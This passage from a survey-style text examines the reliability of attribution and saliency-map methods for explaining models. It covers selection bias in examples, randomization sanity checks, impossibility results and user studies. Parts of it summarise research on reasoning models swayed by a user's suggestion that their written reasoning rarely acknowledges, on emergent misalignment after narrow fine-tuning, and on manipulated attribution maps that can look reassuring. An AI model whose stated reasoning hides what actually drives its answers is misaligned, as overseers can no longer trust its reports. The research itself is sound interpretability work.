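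Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, used attribution to form a hypothesis about reasoning models. They asked two models whether the narrator of a personal story was in the wrong, and sometimes added that the user thought so. This suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and a Gemma model's from 76.2% to 72.6%. But when they searched 500 responses from each model, they found only 113 from DeepSeek and 4 from Gemma that acknowledged the suggestion.

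To find where the suggestion took effect, the researchers trained a small add-on module to edit the model's internal states so that the model behaved as if the suggestion were present or absent. They then used integrated gradients to attribute the module's effect to individual tokens. Many of the highest scores fell on the words of the question and on line breaks, indentation and punctuation, rather than on the words that looked important in the written reasoning.

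The researchers tested this hypothesis with activation patching, swapping the models' own internal states at those tokens between prompts with and without the suggestion. This closed 16% of the gap in output probabilities for Gemma and 19% for DeepSeek. In every comparison, patching the selected tokens had 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of patching the same number of random ones. The results supported the hypothesis, though more than 80% of the gap remained.

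### From one prompt to a general claim

The claim that a model generally reasons differently is about how often something happens, so it requires a sample of prompts and a count. Suppose that in 5% of prompts, the change in attributions happens by chance to fit the researcher's story. The probability of finding at least one such prompt among 60 is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

Even if training had no systematic effect, a researcher who looks through 60 pairs of maps will find three convincing examples on average. The chance of finding at least one is about 95%, and the chance of finding three or more, enough for a figure with three, is about 58%. If a looser story fits 14% of prompts by chance, searching 20 prompts gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one example.

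Choosing prompts at random removes this problem, but a handful is still not enough. If the pattern is absent from a share $q$ of all prompts, the probability that five randomly chosen prompts all show it is $(1-q)^5$. This is still 5% when $q$ is 0.45, so even if all five show the pattern, we can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that it is absent from as many as 45% of prompts.

| Random prompts, all showing the pattern | Highest exception rate still possible (95% bound) |
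|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

These bounds apply only to the set of prompts the researcher sampled from, so 59 random film reviews are no evidence about medical questions. A claim about change also requires the same count in the original model. If 60% of prompts show the pattern after training and 58% showed it before, training has made little difference to how often it appears.

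Five examples per class can still be enough to suggest a hypothesis. For a university course project, *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022) trained a classifier to judge whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They were able to compute integrated gradients for only five random examples per class. In many of these, periods and commas were among the tokens that contributed most to the label "answerable". They then replaced all periods and commas with question marks and dashes in the answerable examples that the model had labeled correctly, and the model's confidence fell on many of them. They didn't try replacing other characters, so part of the drop may be due to the text looking strange.

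Counting across all the tokens can overturn a conclusion that plausible examples would support. *TAME* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The researchers scored all 409,330 response tokens in the training data of a Llama model. Medical terms made up 2.9% of the tokens but received 0.44% of the attribution in the highest-scoring 1%. Words that convey unwarranted certainty received 2.4 times their share. Masking the 40% of tokens with the highest scores reduced the misbehavior by a factor of 23. But some medical terms scored very high, so a researcher could have published real examples that supported the wrong conclusion.

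### Choices that multiply the search

Researchers often examine far more maps than prompts. With three attribution methods, two target outputs, two ways of scaling the colors and three training seeds, a single prompt yields 36 maps. If each map had an independent 5% chance of fitting the researchers' explanation, the chance of at least one fitting would be 84%. Maps of the same prompt usually resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Methods that score a model's internal states also involve a choice of layer, which increases the number of possible maps.

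Choosing which token to discuss widens the search further. Some token always has the largest increase, whatever the training did. If a researcher decides which words would be meaningful only after seeing the map, every word in the prompt is another chance to find an increase that seems meaningful. The increase for "mild" would be much stronger evidence if Ciaperoni and colleagues had predicted in advance that it would be the largest.

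Leavitt and Morcos call such decisions "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from psychology, and point out that cherry-picking can be unintentional. A researcher may see a noisy map, suspect a poor baseline, and change the baseline until the map makes sense. Each step is reasonable, but the researcher would not have scrutinized the map as closely if it had made sense at the start.

Filtering prompts by the model's answers is another hidden choice. Many researchers show attributions only for correct answers, which excludes cases where the same pattern led the model to a wrong answer. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, study failures instead and report their filter in full. For each failure on four benchmarks, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the response, and they required the model to have clearly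 preferred the wrong token. Only 17% to 41% of the failures met these criteria, depending on the benchmark.

Two of the researchers then checked the maps by hand. The most common problem was that the model gave too little weight to relevant words, such as an instruction not to use commas. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was typically enough to stop the model from making the error. These findings are useful for failures with one clear turning point, but most failures did not have one. Even among the selected cases, many math errors remained unexplained.

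Choosing prompts that a model failed can also create an apparent improvement. Tan and colleagues collected prompts on which an early checkpoint of Olmo 3 failed, then followed them through later checkpoints. The preference for the wrong token steadily weakened and the attributions shifted. They interpret this as evidence that training progressively corrects failures, but some of it would happen without any overall progress. If two models each fail on 20% of prompts, independently, the second will succeed on 80% of the first one's failures, although neither model is better. To separate real improvement from this effect, researchers would also have to follow prompts that the early checkpoint got right. The "sweeney" pair has the same weakness, because the original model mislabels it and the retrained model does not.

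### Random, typical, extreme and illustrative examples

What an example can support depends on how the researcher picked it.

| Kind of example | How the researcher picks it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random | By lot from a defined set of prompts | An estimate of how common the pattern is, given enough examples |
| Typical | Near the middle of a measured range | A picture of the ordinary case, but not of the variation |
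| Extreme | The largest or smallest measured effect | The claim that an effect of this size can occur |
| Illustrative | Because it makes the point clearly | Nothing beyond what other evidence already supports |

Readers tend to treat an example as typical unless told otherwise in the caption. In one figure from Im and colleagues, patching makes a model more likely to describe a story's author as feeling "guilt" and less likely to use the word "suspicious". According to their appendix, such figures show the places where the output probabilities changed most, leaving out punctuation, pronouns and words such as "the". The example is therefore extreme, and most tokens changed less. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where an example falls in the distribution of whatever the researchers measured. A caption could state, for instance, that the score for "mild" rose more in this prompt than in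 90% of the others.

### Selected successes in genomics

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, studied how often researchers rely on selected examples in genomics, where attribution methods score the letters of a DNA sequence. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. One of the three researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the model's results. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the explanations, and fewer than 3% ran laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three successes, typically without saying how many other cases they had examined.

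To see what this practice can hide, Zhou and colleagues applied five attribution methods to three models that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. They tested five proteins whose binding sites are known from experiments, so they could check whether the highest-scoring stretch overlapped the true site. The methods disagreed sharply, with an average rank correlation below 0.4 for every pair. No pair shared more than about 13 of their 20 highest-scoring positions.

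The methods' success depended heavily on the protein. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive binding site, all five methods did reasonably well on the model for which the paper gives detailed results, with a median overlap above one half. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero in the vast majority of sequences. Successful examples were still easy to find. The paper shows one in which the scores peak exactly on the binding site, next to a failure in which they peak elsewhere, and reports that such failures are far more common for most of the proteins.

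An attribution can miss the binding site and still represent the model accurately. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so the models may have learned to recognize the region instead of the site. High scores outside the site would then be correct. But masking the highest-scoring positions hardly lowered the predictions for these two proteins, which suggests that the scores were also poor explanations of the models. In either case, a figure showing only a peak on the binding site would mislead readers about what the model had learned.

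### When the dataset makes the pattern

Even honestly chosen examples can mislead if they all come from one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this for single neurons, not token attributions. Researchers often try to find out what a neuron represents by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for a shared theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron can appear to represent one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex, and that its activation pattern can differ between datasets. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

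*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the problem by checking where each neuron's top prompts come from. Every set contains prompts from at least two parts of a large, varied text collection. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. The same check would be easy for token attributions. A researcher who finds that "not" has lost influence in one test set can check whether the change also appears in sentences from another source.

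### When an example is only an illustration

Researchers often answer these criticisms by saying that their evidence is the benchmark results and that the colored text only helps readers picture the argument. This defense is fair when that evidence supports the same claim as the example. The caption should also state how the researchers chose the example. Zhou and colleagues, who are critical of selected examples, accept them if researchers state how the examples were chosen and how representative they are.

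A simple check is to remove the figure and see which conclusions lose their support. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* would still have support for all its main conclusions, because they rest on statistics. Without the "sweeney" figure, Li and colleagues would still have support for their claim that their model relies less on shortcuts, because accuracy on HANS supports it. But HANS does not measure how many words a model uses, so their claim that the model now draws on a wider range of words rests on one sentence pair.

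## Whether the scores depend on what the model learned

Even a representative sample of saliency maps is uninformative if the method would highlight the same words in almost any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) illustrates this with an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image. It uses no trained model, but its output closely resembles some saliency maps of an image classifier. Anyone who expects the classifier to recognize a bird by its shape would take such an outline as confirmation.

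### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomization tests. The first destroys what a trained model has learned. They replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and recomputed the maps, then repeated this for each layer below until the whole network was random. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

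The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new model on them, and compares its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. The new model can memorize its training images (the test required over 95% accuracy on them), but it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method explains a diagnosis from a CT scan the same way when the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

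Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights image regions using one of the network's late layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps and those of a method that combines it with GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation's maps did change visibly after training on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

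The bird was still recognizable in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps after several stages of scrambling. Ranking the pixels by the absolute value of their scores also gave a similar order before and after. But when the researchers kept the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. A person looking at the maps could not see this large change in the scores.

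The input causes this because it is a factor in both methods' scores. Suppose three pixels have the values 10, 1 and 0, and scrambling replaces their gradients with unrelated numbers.

| Pixel value | Gradient before | Score before | Gradient after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The order of the pixels is the same before and after when they are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, because the bright pixel has the largest score and the black one always scores zero. The order reverses when the signs are included. Over thousands of pixels, random signs bring the correlation between the two sets of scores close to zero, even though the outline of the bird remains.

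### The task and the similarity measure matter

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task confounds these tests. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to it, but a random network may too, so two similar maps could both be correct.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network's map should differ from a random network's. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the model had to name the object that belonged to a certain group of categories. With guided backpropagation, the trained model's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one, as did plain gradients.

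Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model using a method whose results don't depend on it, but they worry that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Their examples show that guided backpropagation's maps do depend on the model in some tasks. This is little help to a researcher working with ordinary images, where the maps for trained and random networks can still look alike.

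The result can also depend on the similarity measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity can stay deceptively high because some of the input's structure survives scrambling the model from the top layer down. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), integrated-gradients maps from a fully scrambled image model had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the originals, but a rank correlation of 0.09. For another method, RISE, the figures were 0.999 and −0.08. Smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity even when they rank the image regions differently.

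The measures can disagree in the other direction too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image classifier and compared a new method's maps before and after. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, but a measure of their similarity in visual structure fell to about 0.5. A claim that a method "passes" is therefore incomplete without the measure and the number of scrambled layers.

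### Results for text classifiers

Integrated gradients appear to depend more on what the model learned when they are applied to text than to images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then scrambled its weights from the top layer down. The median cosine similarity between the new and original scores was close to zero. They attribute the contrast with images to how token scores are calculated. Integrated gradients score every number in a token's embedding, and positive and negative values can cancel when these scores are added up. Embeddings also have no visible structure like the outline of a bird.

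Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) report a less reassuring result in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. Using four BERT-type models on four tasks, they compared each trained classifier with a second copy, trained the same way from a different random start, and with an "untrained" copy. The untrained copy had random weights in the layers that turn BERT's output into a label, but BERT's own weights were intact.

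The overlap between two maps was the number of tokens in the top quarter of both, divided by the number in the top quarter of either. Two random quarters of the tokens in a long text would overlap by about 14%.

| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
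| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

With plain gradients, the trained classifier's map was as similar to the untrained copy's map as to an equally good classifier's. Integrated gradients did only slightly better. With SHAP, which estimates a token's contribution by removing many different combinations of tokens, the trained classifier's map was clearly more similar to the equally good classifier's map than to the untrained copy's.

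Different treatment of signs probably explains part of the disagreement with Kokhlikyan and colleagues. They summed the signed scores within each embedding, whereas Zafar and colleagues used the length of each token's attribution vector, which is always positive. Using this length, as Li and colleagues do, discards the sign, which is the part of the score that responded most clearly to scrambling.

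The high overlap may also be partly correct, for the reason Yona and Greenfeld give. The untrained copy still contained a working BERT, and the words that BERT represents most strongly may well have the greatest effect on a random layer above it. Zafar and colleagues also found that removing the highest-scoring tokens from the untrained copy's input changed its prediction sooner than removing random tokens did, so the attributions were somewhat accurate even for a classifier that had learned nothing about its task.

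A score can also depend on a model other than the one under study. *Double Trouble* (2021) examines a method that replaces each word with alternatives suggested by BERT and records how the classifier's output changes. In "hot air balloons", BERT can predict each word from the other two with near certainty, so the replacement it suggests is almost always the original word. The word then gets a low score however much the classifier depends on it. When the researchers scrambled the classifier's last layer, the size of these scores changed about 1.5 times less than the size of scores obtained by deleting words.

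Scoring whole sentences gives more stable results than scoring tokens. In *More Than Words* (2021), two trained copies agreed on the entire top quarter of sentences in 53% of film reviews, while a trained and an untrained copy shared no top-quarter sentences in 49%. Some of this stability comes from ranking fewer units. An eight-sentence review has only two sentences in its top quarter, so complete agreement is much easier than with hundreds of tokens.

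### A retrained model differs far less than a scrambled one

Sarpong and Commey call the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. Passing is especially weak evidence that a method suits before-and-after comparisons. Scrambling destroys everything a model has learned, while fine-tuning usually changes its behavior on some prompts and leaves most of its knowledge intact. A method that detects scrambling may therefore miss the effects of fine-tuning.

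Zafar and colleagues found that, for integrated gradients, the average overlap was 56% between two equally good classifiers and 50% between a trained and an untrained one. If a retrained model's map overlaps with the original's by 53%, we can't tell from that number alone how much the retraining changed.

Chance differences between training runs also appear in other fields. *Signal or noise?* studied networks that classify heart recordings and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from accurate models trained with different seeds. The correlation was 0.57 for recognizing a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter. Training classifiers for more robust explanations helps only partly. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), half of the comparisons between copies still showed an overlap below 50%.

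*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two models can agree on every label and still have completely different gradients. This is compatible with implementation invariance, which requires integrated gradients to agree only when two models give the same output scores. Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 can both mean "positive", so a word may change a model's score without changing its label. The paper takes differing attributions as a sign that the models reach their predictions differently, which may be right, but the difference need not affect any label.

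Zafar and colleagues list several studies that deliberately altered inputs or models to produce misleading attributions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite experiments that manipulated an input's attribution map through nearly invisible changes to the input. A developer could therefore publish a reassuring new map even though the model's decisions had not improved.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

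*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose a model's output depends on a single word, whose strength runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the actual prompt. By completeness, the word's attribution is the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The table gives outputs for three such models. Each model's output changes linearly between the listed points.

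| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of weakening the word slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | Output falls |
| B | 0 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 | Output rises |
| C | 4 | 1.8 | 2 | −2 | Output falls |

If training turns model A into model B, the delta attribution is zero, even though a slight change in the word now has the opposite effect. If training turns A into C, nothing changes near the prompt, but the delta is −4, which comes entirely from the model's response to inputs closer to the baseline.

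The theorem has two main conditions. First, the baseline must lie outside the neighborhood of the input that the researcher is asking about, as an all-zero baseline normally does. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behavior inside that neighborhood with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Under these conditions, for any behavior inside the neighborhood and any attribution score, some model in the class has both.

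It follows that no rule for inferring nearby behavior from the score can be guaranteed to beat guessing:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case probability of detecting a property that the model has, such as reacting to a change in the word. Specificity is its worst-case probability of finding the property absent when the model lacks it. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

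Attributions might still work on real trained networks even if they fail in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables of measurements and three of them image collections. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and similar methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set every input to zero than with one that set each input to its minimum.

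None of these experiments used language models, and the proof is for inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. It is less clear what counts as a small change to a text. Replacing "mild" with "slight" might qualify, but deleting a sentence would not. Completeness gives the exact effect of replacing a word with the baseline only when the model depends on that word alone, as the earlier example with "or" and "and" showed.

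The theorem leaves several things possible. Gradients reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all of these methods work on linear models. For other questions, a researcher can query the model directly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a rate $L$, and an effect counts as real if it reaches at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random changes to one input, there is a test that never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

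$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.1, for instance, 22 queries give a 90% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. In an example with ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 queries for a similar result.

### Tests where the right answer is known

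In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) trained networks to follow known rules so that they could check attributions against those rules. Each image contained some combination of a letter, a large box and a small box. Under one simple rule, the label depended only on the large box. Under a more complex rule, the label depended on the large box if the small box was present and on the letter otherwise. The researchers confirmed that each network followed its rule by testing it on new images that differed in a single object.

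They counted an attribution as successful if more than half of its total fell on the objects that the rule used. On the two simple rules, most of the ten methods were successful on average. On the five complex rules, every method did worse, and integrated gradients barely reached the threshold. Plain gradients did poorly even on the simple rules, although they had passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

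Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, which is the most important result for before-and-after comparisons. In one image, the large box appeared to be the most important object even for a network that used only the letter. If further training had replaced one rule with another, nobody could have identified the change from these maps. The images were very simple, which should have made the task easier, and adding photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds made the worst results even worse.

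In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) tracked attributions during training. They took photographs of similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered all the images in one class, for example by adding a watermark. A network could do better than chance only by using the alteration, so its reliance on the altered area had to grow as its accuracy rose.

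The attributions mostly failed to show this change. SHAP followed the growing reliance on a watermark fairly well, but the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations of method and alteration. The five methods tested did not include integrated gradients. This is still the most direct evidence in this area about comparing checkpoints, because the change was certainly real and most of the methods largely missed it.

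They ran a similar test on beer reviews. After assigning labels at random, they changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the total attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words. This result is more relevant to attention than to attribution methods. For attribution methods, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) cites experiments by Bastings and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in text and found that each method's success varied with the type of shortcut and the method's settings.

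Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend that developers first do a dry run, training a model that must use a known feature and checking that their method highlights it. To test a claim about retraining, developers could likewise fine-tune a copy of the model so that it must start using a particular word, then check whether that word has the largest delta.

Even an accurate score can mislead readers about which inputs carry information. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that integrated gradients, SHAP and many other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which are statistically unrelated to the correct answer. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor then gets a substantial score, although its reading alone reveals nothing about the signal. Similarly,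 a word that gains influence after training may help the model correct for noise in other words.

### Recent tests on large language models

Recent comparisons on chat models have mostly tested whether high-scoring tokens matter to the output. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in one popular measure. The measure keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, then records how well the model's output is preserved. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60% of the tokens, compared with about 20% for one whose scores average 0.2, so it can look more faithful simply because the model receives more of the prompt.

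Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of tokens. After rescaling, no method was consistently best on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B at finding tokens sufficient to preserve the output. Their own method did well at finding tokens whose removal disrupted it. Differences in score size could also distort a comparison of two checkpoints, since attributions might appear to become more faithful after training only because the scores had grown.

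Many attribution methods are also less accurate when the evidence is spread across many words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared its method with many others, including integrated gradients, on Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy of every other method dropped sharply on film reviews, where many words express the sentiment. Most claims about reasoning would require a harder test than one in which a single word decides the answer.

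Tan and colleagues use attributions to judge whether a larger model has improved. They took prompts on which the smallest Qwen3 model preferred a wrong token and ran larger Qwen3 models on them. Where a larger model corrected the error, the instruction, the request and the answer so far all received scores against the wrong token. Where the error remained, the scores were nearly the same in every model. Tan and colleagues conclude that the larger models genuinely improve, and suggest that such shifts in scores can distinguish real changes in reasoning from superficial ones.

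The paper's method divides the preference for the wrong token among the inputs, and the scores add up to that preference at least roughly. Once a model prefers the right token, the total has to become negative, whether the model has understood the instruction or memorized a pattern. The change in the instruction's own score, from slightly positive or zero to clearly negative, is more informative. One of the prompts forbids commas, and the smallest model uses one anyway. Deleting that instruction and checking whether the larger model then uses the comma would show whether the instruction was the reason it left the comma out.

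## How people read highlighted words

Even when the scores are accurate, a reader who turns the colors into a statement about the model adds a lot of information that the colors don't contain. For example, if a map of the headache prompt shows "mild" in dark red, the color alone may not show whether the word raised or lowered the score, which output the score was for, how large the effect was, or whether the word mattered only in combination with "headache".

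Readers fill these gaps with their own account of why the word matters. Someone who sees "mild" in red will probably think the model took the symptoms less seriously, because the word would affect a person that way. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) argues from research in psychology that a highlight is especially striking when the reader already has firm beliefs about the highlighted feature, and that the highlight then draws attention away from other features and leads the reader to give the highlighted one too much credit for the result. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study with images, found that saliency maps led people to notice the highlighted features and call them important, but people still found it hard to tell from a map how the model's score would change if a feature were absent.

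*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that gives a second language model a colored map and a summary of the most influential tokens, and has it write an explanation for the reader. The tool also checks the explanation's faithfulness. But the map and summary don't show why a token mattered, so any reason in the explanation has to come from the second model.

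### Pictures with captions

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what an image classifier relies on. The researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. For one network the captions always named the object, and for another they were random words. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each one relied on the picture itself.

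Fifty crowdworkers then looked at maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker saw maps from only one network, four at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to that network. Workers correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either rated the two without a significant difference or rated the wrong one higher. They were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

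For taxis, both networks relied mainly on the picture. Yet in one comparison, workers thought the caption mattered more than the picture for the network trained with accurate captions, and saw no clear difference between the two for the network trained with random captions. Anyone comparing these two sets of ratings would have reported a shift away from the caption.

This experiment cannot distinguish errors caused by poor attribution maps from errors caused by people misreading them. Whenever one attribution method conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so the maps probably caused some of the errors.

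### Long words, strong words and neighbors

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) colored words at random to study the reader alone. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The color was the only information about the model, so ideally only the color would have affected the 7,500 ratings.

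A word's shade had by far the largest effect on how important people rated it, so they broadly understood the maps. But longer words also seemed more important, up to about eight letters, probably because they cover a larger colored area. Words in short sentences seemed more important than words in long ones, and ratings rose gradually during the session. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than fairly neutral ones, which suggests that people partly rated how important they themselves found the words. One worker gave a red period only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a period should matter.

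The workers' rating of a word also depended partly on how its color ranked within the sentence, so the rating could change even if the color stayed the same. This is a problem for before-and-after figures, even when both maps use the same color scale. A word with an unchanged score may seem to have gained importance if the words around it have faded.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, and then with 60 new participants and real integrated-gradients scores for English reviews. Word length distorted the ratings in all three experiments. Sentence length and display order distorted them in the two experiments with random colors, and rank distorted them in the two with English reviews. The effect of strongly positive or negative words did not reappear with integrated gradients.

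If "New" and "York" have separate scores, the shade of "New" may also change how important "York" looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this with 100 crowdworkers and 150 Wikipedia sentences in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. With random colors, a darker word on the left could make the next word look more important if the two formed a phrase. Darker neighbors that did not form a phrase with the word made it look less important. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right and could make a word look more or less important. Because the pattern varied, they claim only to have proved that such effects exist. They also found the word-length effect again.

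Highlighted words are hard to interpret partly because meaning often belongs to phrases. *CafGa* (2025) gives the example "made it worth it", where no single word expresses the approval. Its software lets users group words and then scores each group as a unit. In 64% of comparisons, participants rated explanations with human-made groups as the most helpful. But people can find an explanation helpful without understanding the model any better.

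### Maps that match expectations

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) measured both helpfulness and accuracy. Its 136 participants read short texts with questions and answers, and judged whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw words highlighted by integrated gradients or by conservative LRP, another attribution method. Others saw words that people had picked in an earlier round, only the answer itself highlighted, or no highlights. The remaining groups got written explanations or none.

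| Highlighting | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| None | 79% |
| Conservative LRP | 73% |
| Words picked by people | 72% |
| Only the answer | 72% |

Participants rated words picked by people 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than words picked by integrated gradients, but they did not judge the answers any better with the human-picked words. The differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance. People who trusted the system more tended to do worse, partly because half the answers were wrong by design.

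Pafla and colleagues suggest that readers approve of a map when it highlights the words they would have picked themselves, and call this "explanation confirmation bias". They admit that they did the same while preparing the study, considering a map good when it matched their own choice of words and feeling disappointed when it didn't.

Whether the answer was correct affected the ratings more than the type of highlighting did. The maps for wrong answers may have been worse, but a map may also look more sensible beside a correct answer. In the "sweeney" figure, only the retrained model is right, so readers have a reason to prefer its map before they look at the colors.

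### Predicting what a model will do

A stricter test of understanding is whether people can predict a model's behavior on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five kinds of explanation this way, and none clearly improved predictions on text. One that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings for quality but did not clearly improve predictions.

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 crowdworkers studied a classifier's decisions on film reviews, with explanations for 40 of them, and then predicted its decisions on 20 new ones. Those who had seen explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered versions of a text, were right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for attention weights and 75% for random explanations. The groups were too small for these differences to be statistically significant, but the results give no sign that real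 explanations helped people predict the decisions better than random ones did.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), participants guessed whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to make the model less confident. The model's output and the highlights updated as they typed. Participants later did the same with new reviews and no highlights. For a BERT model, people who had practiced with highlights from LIME or integrated gradients were no better at lowering its confidence than people who had practiced without highlights.

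People did become better at the task after seeing word weights from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT. These weights may have been more useful on new reviews because they apply to every review, whereas a saliency map describes only one. Over 40% of participants' edits fell on highlighted words, so they weren't simply ignoring the highlights.

Studies of images have had mixed results. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared results with and without saliency maps. Of these, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report different results for different tasks or measures. They don't measure the size of the effects.

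Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for biases, such as a classifier's reliance on something irrelevant in the picture. They helped little when people had to classify images themselves or understand why a model confused two similar species. Müller's explanation is that a map shows where the important features are, but not what the model does with them. If the same is true of text, highlighted words may help reveal that a retrained model still uses a shortcut, but are much less useful for showing that it now understands a sentence.

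People can make mistakes even when they use highlights to look for biases. Müller cites a study in which people wrongly assumed that whatever the map highlighted was relevant if the image was correctly classified and irrelevant if it was misclassified. The same study warns that experts may stop searching once they find an apparent bug in a few examples, but it describes only one such case among 18 participants, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

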